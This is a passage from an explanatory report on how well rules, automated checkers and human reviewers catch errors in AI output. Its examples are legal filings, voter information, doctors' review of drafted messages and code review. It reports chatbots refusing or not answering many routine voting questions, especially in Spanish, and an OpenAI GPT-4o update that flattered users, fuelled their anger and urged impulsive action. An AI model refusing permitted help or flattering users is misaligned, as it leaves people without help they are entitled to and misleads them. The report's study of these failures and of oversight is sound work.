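Every student did two assignments with each tool and two with neither, and every assignment was done by a group using each tool and a group using neither. This prevents an unusually able group or an unusually easy assignment from making one of the tools look better than it is. Law professors graded the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Students reported their own times, and the researchers calculated productivity by dividing quality by minutes.

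The working paper's results below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) and, for the students without AI, from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025). The gains are relative to working without AI.

| Result | Vincent (grounded) | o1-preview (ungrounded) | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 3 | 11 | 4 |
| Quality gain, in four of six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% | |
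| Time saved, in five of six | 14–37% | 12–28% | |
| Productivity gain, in five of six | 38–115% | 34–140% | |

The published abstract gives productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement. Most of the quality gains came from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, except that o1-preview helped when students had to analyse a single document they already had.

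The hallucination counts are small. If all 127 students finished, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, so there were about 1.2 hallucinations per 100 pieces with Vincent, 4.3 with o1-preview and 1.6 with no AI. Vincent and no AI differ by one hallucination, which is no evidence of a real difference. The gap between the two tools is more suggestive. If both were equally prone to error and each hallucination were independent, a split at least as uneven as 3 to 11 would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But one careless student could submit several hallucinations, so they probably weren't independent, which weakens the evidence further.

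The working paper nevertheless concluded that grounding "does indeed reduce hallucinations". The published abstract says only that Vincent avoids introducing more of them. That still counts against the worry that students would trust plausible links and hand in more errors than they would have made without the tool.

But the trial cannot show that grounding was responsible. vLex built Vincent on GPT-4o, a different model from o1-preview, and added ready-made prompts that depend on the user's task and documents. Any of these differences could have affected the counts. According to the registry entry, the trial aimed to measure the combined effect of such additions. Isolating the effect of grounding would require a trial in which everyone used the same model and interface, and participants were randomly assigned to have document search on or off.

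Another weakness is that the team registered the trial on 20 December 2024, after running it in October and early November. The registration is therefore not evidence that they chose their outcomes before seeing the data.

Vincent's rate of 3 hallucinations in roughly 254 pieces of work is far lower than the audit's 17% to 33%, but the two results are hard to compare. The audit tested different products on deliberately difficult questions and scored their raw answers, whereas the students could correct a tool's mistakes before submitting. The two teams may also have counted different kinds of error, since a made-up case is easier to notice in a finished memo than a real case with a slightly wrong description.

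The trial also had no clients, so it could measure what the students did but not any resulting injury. Practising lawyers might check citations more carefully than the students because they have more at stake, or less carefully because they are busy.

### Wrong answers about voting

Most people encounter grounding through ordinary chatbots that search the web. The day before the November midterm elections, the US broadcaster NPR reported on a large test of these chatbots in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). The consultancy Dewey Digital ran the test for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, whose founder summarised the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

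The researchers took common questions from Google's search suggestions and put them, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers with about 1.57 million citations. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

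Error rates varied widely by chatbot. Claude was wrong or out of date in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample contained equal numbers of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7%. A search that returns a page about an earlier election would likely lead to an outdated answer, but the published summary does not break the errors down by cause.

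Refusals, which avoid wrong answers but leave users without help, were also common, especially in Spanish. When the researchers asked the same voting questions in both languages, 32% of the Spanish attempts produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the results. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) relays the exchange from NPR's report. Anthropic's spokesperson said the researchers had done part of their work through the programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar.

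If the non-profit is right, the website's extra safeguards did little for these questions. That would not show that grounding was useless, because neither side has said which safeguards were missing or whether web search was one of them. The comparison could be valuable evidence because it tests the same model with and without some of its usual safeguards. But it was internal, and if it was small, it could easily have missed a real difference.

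Nobody knows how many voters acted on a wrong answer. Usage figures are rare in this field, but Anthropic disclosed that in one week in September 2026, about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. The figure does not cover questions about deadlines and polling places, where a wrong answer could prevent someone from voting.

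## Fabricated citations in court filings despite rules and firm policies

Outside that trial, courts have found invented or misdescribed authorities in more than 2,000 real cases, despite several layers of rules that should prevent this.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

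### Who gets hurt

The opposing side is usually harmed first, because its lawyers have to search for cases that don't exist. Judge Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that these errors waste the opposing party's and the court's time and money, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that another New York judge complained of having to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of "resolving a routine matter of civil procedure".

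Clients can lose much more. A lawyer defending a company in a trademark lawsuit filed papers with nonexistent cases or misattributed quotes three times, and the judge responded by entering a default judgment against the company (Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes*). The penalty was a safeguard meant to deter harm, but it also harmed the client.

Many fabricated citations do less damage. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who file them still win because they were right on the merits. Nobody has counted how many people lost a case they would have won without the fabricated citations.

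### The layers

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before ChatGPT. In federal courts, Rule 11 makes the lawyer who signs a document responsible for it, whatever tool produced the text. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months. The judges held that confirming that a cited case exists and is roughly on topic is not enough, because a competent lawyer "must also read and reason" (Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*).

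Some judges have added standing orders, which are instructions for every case in their court. One in the Southern District of Texas cautions everyone against using AI without checking its output. Florida's court rules now require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). But the Fifth Circuit, which hears appeals from Texas, considered requiring lawyers to certify how they use AI and decided against it.

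Law firms have their own policies. The American Bar Association told managing lawyers in July 2024 that they must set clear rules on AI. Firms also rely on supervising lawyers to review a junior colleague's draft before it goes to court.

Sanctions follow the failure and are meant to make other lawyers more careful. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, found in Charlotin's records that US lawyers who had to pay paid a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. Some judges impose no sanctions. In one appeal, the Seventh Circuit only reminded a lawyer to take care, though a dissenting judge wanted sanctions for "an astonishing number" of bad citations (UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*).

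Firm policies and professional discipline apply only to lawyers. Someone who sues a landlord without a lawyer has no supervisor and no licence to lose, and may never have heard that chatbots invent cases.

### Charlotin's count

Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) gives the US figures up to 27 July 2026. The lawyer counts for 2023 and 2024 in the table below come from Vaquill AI.

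| US cases | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 37 | 524 | 668 |
| Self-represented people | – | – | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 4 | 14 | 208 | 256 |
| Lawyers' share | 36% | 38% | 40% | 38% |
| Cases with a fine | – | – | 97 | 58 |

A few of the other cases involve expert witnesses, and eight involve judges. By 10 October 2026 the US total had reached 1,492 cases, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. The worldwide total was 2,334 in late November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

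Judges imposed fines in 19% of the 2025 cases and 9% of the 2026 ones, so punishment has not so far grown as fast as the number of cases. This is evidence against Langham's view that the sanctions show judges have run out of patience. Some of the 2026 cases may still end in a fine, because judges often ask for an explanation before they decide on a penalty.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing reference and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. He leaves out mere allegations, except in a few decisions where he judges AI use likely enough to include them. A fabricated citation is therefore counted only if the other side or the judge notices it, the judge writes about it and connects it to AI, and Charlotin learns of the decision. It is not counted if the parties settle first, or if it makes no difference to the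 outcome and the judge ignores it. In July 2025 he told NPR that he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News (2025)).

Most of the records don't identify the tool that caused the errors. Vaquill AI found a named tool in only 117 of the 587 US lawyer cases. About 57 of these involved ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 involved Claude, and between 30 and 40 involved products sold specifically to lawyers. The 2024 audit showed that grounded legal tools make errors, but we can't tell from these counts whether they cause fewer bad filings than ChatGPT does, because we don't know how many lawyers use each tool or which tools were involved in the other 470 cases.

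In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%.

Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of the list even if every firm were equally careless. Their share of the list therefore does not show that large firms' policies work. Lawyers working alone may be more likely to file fabricated citations, because they have no colleague to check a draft and often no subscription to a good legal database. But Pfefferkorn did not calculate a rate by firm size, which would require the number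 of AI-assisted filings from firms of each size.

### What failed at firms that had safeguards

Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, had the sort of policy that the American Bar Association asks for. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished them. In April 2026 the firm nevertheless apologised for filing an emergency motion with invented citations in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. Lawyers at an opposing firm found the errors, which filled a three-page list, as ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports.

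In a letter to the judge quoted in Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, Andrew Dietderich, a partner, said the people preparing the motion had not followed the firm's AI policy. The firm's ordinary citation review then missed the invented citations, leaving the opposing lawyers to find them. The review also missed other mistakes that seem to have been at least partly human, so it may have been weak before anyone at the firm used AI.

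This account comes from the firm, which has an interest in blaming a lapse rather than the design of its policy. The design matters, though, because a firm can block access to a tool until a lawyer finishes a course, whereas the instruction to check every citation works only if a busy person follows it.

At Gordon Rees, another large firm, a lawyer filed papers with fabricated citations in the bankruptcy of an Alabama hospital and then told the court that she had not used AI. The firm admitted in October 2025 that this was a lie and repaid more than $55,000 to the opposing law firms (Bloomberg Law's *Gordon Rees Admits AI Misuse in Hospital Bankruptcy, Repays Fees* (2025)). The judge reprimanded her under Rule 9011, the bankruptcy courts' version of the duty to file accurate papers, and ordered her to send his opinion to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all her active cases (Bloomberg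 Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations*). The court did not sanction the firm (ABA Journal's *BigLaw firm won't be sanctioned for hallucinated cases after paying attorney fees*). The lawyer had failed to check the citations, and nobody else at the firm caught them before they reached the court.

In February 2026 opposing lawyers in a California lawsuit accused Gordon Rees of filing another unreliable brief, according to Above the Law's *Am Law 100 Firm Accused Of Filing Brief Riddled With AI Hallucinations* (2026). The firm had argued that a court should not end a case against someone who says they are willing to cooperate. It cited a real decision in support, but the opposing lawyers say that decision held the opposite. This is an accusation, not a finding, so by itself it would not qualify for Charlotin's database. If the accusation is correct, this is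 the subtler kind of error that the 2024 audit warned about, and looking up the citation would not have revealed it.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer whose brief contained nonexistent quotations even though his firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. He chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, so he almost certainly knew the risk. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases in place. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 but did not penalize the firm.

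Supervision also fails in ordinary ways. In a 2025 case involving the firms K&L Gates and Ellis George, colleagues copied one lawyer's AI-generated citations into the final brief without checking them. After a court-appointed official questioned two citations, the lawyers filed a corrected version with at least six other AI errors (LawSites' *AI Hallucinations Strike Again* (2025)). In a federal case in Delaware, the local lawyer who was supposed to vouch for an out-of-town team's brief said he received it at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

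These cases show how the layers fail, but not how often, because a fake citation that a lawyer deletes before filing leaves no public record.

### Automatic citation checking

Invented cases should be the easiest error to catch. Anyone can paste a citation into a free web page from Free Law Project, a non-profit, and see which case it belongs to. But Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the page does not show whether the case supports the argument, which a careful reader still has to judge.

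Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI could do more of the work of checking citations. The Princeton researchers took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs written before ChatGPT and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The resulting dataset, LePhantomCite, has 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are bad.

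The best system was GPT-5 with access to legal databases. It caught 84.4% of the bad citations, but its F1 score was only 55%. This score combines recall, the share of bad citations that the system catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The results imply a precision of about 41%, so roughly six in ten alarms were false. As with the filters in RealHarm, the share of false alarms would probably be higher in ordinary use, where errors are rarer.

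The Princeton system reliably detected nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It caught 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misstated rulings, but only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes the same weakness in other models, which accepted citations to the right case but the wrong page. The Princeton system also found a few citation errors that human lawyers had made in the original briefs. Citation mistakes therefore happen without AI too, although wholly invented cases used to be very rare.

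Liu and colleagues also asked whether the problem would go away as models improved. They gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight models that had each been the default for free ChatGPT users, and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name given belonged to a different case. The rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. In a shorter account, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they conclude that free and low-cost models are probably not improving at this task.

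These rates are per citation, so a document with more citations is more likely to contain a fake. If every citation were equally likely to be fake, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at the 2024 rate and a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Self-represented people are the most likely to depend on free models and have the least access to commercial databases. The experiment stops at the end of 2025, so it doesn't measure how the free models of late 2026 perform.

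### Do the rules fail, or does AI use grow faster?

The simplest reading of Charlotin's series is that the rules have failed. US cases rose from 37 to 524 in a single year, after years of publicity about *Mata* and a warning from the American Bar Association. There were 668 cases in the first seven months of 2026, more than twice the 2025 daily rate. One federal judge in Indiana, quoted by Liu and colleagues, raised the penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct".

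Alternatively, rules may make each filing safer while more people use AI and courts catch more of the errors. As with the incident databases, the count depends on use and detection as well as on harm per use. Rules on checking are meant to reduce only the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication.

The count rose about 14-fold between 2024 and 2025, but this doesn't show whether the rules helped or had no effect, because nobody has measured how much AI-assisted filings increased or how much more likely a fabrication became to end up in the database. If both quadrupled, the count would have risen 16-fold with filers no more careful than before, so a 14-fold rise would mean that the share of AI-assisted filings with a fabrication fell by 11%. If both only tripled, that share rose by 57%.

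Detection almost certainly improved. Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, so he had to search back for those from 2023 and 2024 but could add later ones as they appeared. He now also uses automated searches, and readers send him cases. Judges have also learned to look for fabricated citations, and the Fifth Circuit has cited his database in a ruling.

There is less evidence on AI use. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. That increase is too small to explain much, but the survey counted users, not the documents they draft. No comparable figure exists for self-represented people, who account for most of the cases.

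Only lawyers face firm policies and professional discipline, so comparing them with self-represented people is a rough test of those measures. If the measures were working well and nothing else differed between the groups, lawyers' share of the cases should be shrinking. It has stayed between 36% and 40% every year. This counts somewhat against the professional rules, but the groups differ in other ways that could hide a real improvement. Lawyers may have taken up AI faster than the public, or judges may be more inclined to write about a lawyer's mistake than a layperson's.

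Robert reports that Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, not rules. Some of the decline may disappear as he adds older cases, because decisions take time to reach him. He added 150 cases between 10 October and late November, and at least 33 of them must date from before October, because he has logged only 117 from the fourth quarter.

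A lasting decline in the count would not prove that fewer filings contain false law, either, because the errors may just have become less visible. As early as February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* reports that its database holds roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023, which works out to one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that this rate excludes undetected errors. The larger problem is that most of these cases probably involved no AI, so the rate is a poor measure of the risk in filings that did.

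Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) summarises a proposal to make courts report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office. Charlotin would no longer have to search for these sanctions, but the reports would still omit invented cases that judges overlook. Liu and colleagues suggest that courts screen filings automatically to save clerks' time. If courts screened a random sample each month and had a person check the flagged citations, they could also measure how often filings contain invented cases, including those judges miss. Researchers would still need a comparison, such as between judges with and without standing orders, to learn whether a particular rule had reduced that rate.

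## Human review of AI drafts, AI-written code and model releases

The law firms that filed invented citations relied on a person to check a model's work. Clinics, software companies and AI developers also use human review, and experiments and internal records show how much their reviewers catch.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose a parent tells a clinic that a child is vomiting and unusually thirsty, and a model drafts a reply about stomach bugs. The child may have a dangerous complication of diabetes. To stop the draft from going out, the doctor who reviews it has to notice that it doesn't mention diabetes and judge that the omission matters. The doctor needs enough time to do both, and the authority to hold the reply back.

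Automation bias makes people less likely to notice a machine's mistakes. According to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises work by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who explained the bias as a problem of how people allocate attention. Someone with several things to watch will put less effort into checking a machine that is usually right. Omissions are especially easy to miss because nothing on the page draws attention to them.

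Expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but does not fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

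*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people also defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

Reviewers often have little time. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* reports that American primary care doctors typically spend an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages. That averages 36 seconds each, though some messages need only a glance. A doctor who checks every draft properly may lose the time the draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and concluded that editing an AI draft may take longer than writing the reply, according to *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*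 (2026).

Reviewers' authority varies between workplaces. A doctor can refuse to send an AI-drafted reply, but someone who tests a new model before release may only be able to advise. A programmer can usually block a colleague's change, but may hesitate if the company has told everyone to produce more.

### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients to see whether doctors would catch them. Twenty practising primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 drafts in a simulation. These details come from Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

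Four of the drafts contained errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, the complication in the example above, as a stomach virus.

On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least another 20% edited it but left the error in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the tool and 75% believed its drafts were safe to use.

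That puts b, the share blocked in the formula for injuries averted, at about one third. Review was therefore better than sending the drafts unread, but much worse than a clinic might assume when a doctor has approved every message. The estimate is rough because it comes from 20 doctors and four errors, and the doctors may have taken less care than they would with real patients. No doctors in the experiment wrote replies from scratch, so it doesn't measure how often unaided doctors would have missed the same warning signs.

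Errors were also common in this test, at 4 in 18 drafts. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, better models would make reviewers less watchful. In an invented example, if a model's error rate falls from 10 in 100 drafts to 2, and the share of errors that doctors catch falls from 60% to 30%, patients receive 1.4 wrong replies per 100 instead of 4. But review stops only 0.6 errors per 100 instead of 6. A clinic that saw its complaints fall might credit the reviewers when the improvement came from the model.

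### Trials of wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan, tested whether training protects doctors from errors in AI suggestions. The 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) with no deliberate errors, and the other half could consult suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

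| | Genuine suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the reasoning score runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, the loss on the other half was probably about twice the average. The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so haste alone is unlikely to explain the result.

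However, the comparison group received good advice, so part of the gap is help that the other group didn't get. The trial therefore cannot show that doctors with bad advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* made that comparison in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, and reports that wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy significantly below its baseline.

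Doctors did better when they had to answer before seeing the AI's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 doctors working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering, the doctors saw the answer and citations from CORA, a grounded AI tool. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

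This is good evidence that the tool helps doctors. Whether doctors help the tool is a separate matter, and more relevant to a clinic deciding what a review gate adds. The published counts imply the following totals for the 736 decisions:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right (644) | 577 | 67 |
| CORA wrong (92) | 31 | 61 |

CORA was right 87.5% of the time. The doctors avoided 31 of its 92 errors, about a third, which is close to the share that doctors caught in Biro's study. But they gave a wrong answer in 67 cases where CORA was right, so they would have scored higher by accepting every answer.

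The result shows that a reviewer can make things worse as well as better. Measuring only the errors that reviewers catch would hide this. The result does not justify removing the doctor from a clinic, because the questions came from public collections that may have been in the model's training data, and a doctor seeing a real patient can examine the patient and ask more questions.

The audit of legal research tools raised the worry that a working link might discourage people from checking. Chanda and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When doctors started with the right answer and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the convincing citations. Some of the difference may arise because the questions where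 CORA found plausible support for a wrong answer were harder.

### Trials that could have shown a benefit from review

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, compared the same documents before and after doctors reviewed them. A Google system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then drafted a medical note and a message to the patient. Experienced primary care doctors edited the drafts and decided whether to send the message. Other doctors then rated the original and edited versions.

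The edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. They did not produce a statistically significant improvement in the treatment plans. The reviewers consistently corrected details that the model had invented, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. Some of these changes may matter more to a patient than a rating of the diagnosis. The raters may also have disagreed with the reviewers about what a good note should contain, since some reviewers were thinking about billing or the next doctor to read it. Reviewing took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study, but the doctors found it mentally demanding.

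A trial in five British secondary schools had better results for the people who received the reviewed drafts. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), researchers from Google and the maths platform Eedi randomly assigned tutoring sessions to a human tutor or to Google's LearnLM model, with a human tutor approving, editing or replacing every message the model drafted. Pupils in the AI sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% answered correctly, compared with 60.7%. The 95% interval for the difference, from −1.4 to 12.4 points, includes zero.

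The combination of model and tutor evidently worked, but every AI message was reviewed, so the review's contribution is unknown. There may have been little to correct, since tutors sent 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and most of their edits adjusted the pacing or tone. A check after the trial found five factual errors and nothing harmful, but it seems to have covered only the messages tutors had changed. If so, it would have missed any errors in the drafts they sent unchanged.

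In the largest of these medical trials, a model checked clinicians' work instead of the reverse. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to use medical records with or without AI assistance. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better in the AI group.

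The patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. Even with more than 9,000 patients, the study was too small to determine whether AI had a modest benefit. The other studies of doctors described here assessed only doctors' answers or documents, so any improvements they found may not mean better health for patients.

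The Kenyan clinicians also often didn't fully follow good advice. In a sample of 1,000 severe alerts, experts rated the model's output as safe and appropriate in 92%, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% and ignored it in 23.2%. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, and people may respond differently to an alert that interrupts their work than to a finished draft they have to approve.

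Another trial in real practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessment. A computer could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the assessment from the notes of doctors who did not. The doctors may have exercised independent judgement, or they may have barely read the assessment. If they ignored it, their patients were protected from its errors but also missed any benefit from it.

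### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep unusually good records of review. A programmer proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before the programmer merges it. If the change causes problems, someone can revert it, which restores the old code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They met the target in ten months. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried the company's label for AI-written changes.

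The total volume rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
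| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the period, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Reviewers probably did not find time to read twice as many changes with the same care, although someone can read a change carefully and have nothing to say. They seem to have spread roughly the same amount of attention over more changes.

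The same decline has not happened everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same as before coding agents existed. The rate for AI-written ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. A few prolific contributors with little oversight could produce this pattern. Among what the paper calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many coding agents, the review rate fell from about 50% before the agents arrived to below 30%.

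### Whether reverts measure harm

At the company that doubled its output, reverts declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they cannot rule out other downsides.

Human review may never have prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts, or the automated reviewers may have caught them instead. The company introduced AI authors and AI reviewers over the same period, so the data can't separate these explanations. Either one would support spending less on human review, but only if reverts are a reasonable measure of what goes wrong.

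The number of reverts tracks noticed inconveniences more closely than it tracks harm. A revert occurs only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of fixing it with another pull request. A security hole may go unnoticed for years and then expose thousands of customers' records. A team may also revert a harmless change because it launched a feature too early.

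The total number of reverts can also rise while the share of pull requests reverted falls. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. On these estimates, each change was less likely to be reverted, but customers are affected by the total number of faults in a month, which may well have gone up.

The rise in bug fixes is similarly ambiguous. Fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features. The extra fixes may have repaired old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no access to the company's records of reported problems. Monthly counts of outages, security incidents and customer complaints would come closer to measuring harm.

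### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A single decision in release review affects far more people. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review.

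Automated tests measured abilities such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mainly with malicious users but also covered the model's answers about subjects like suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, an A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version.

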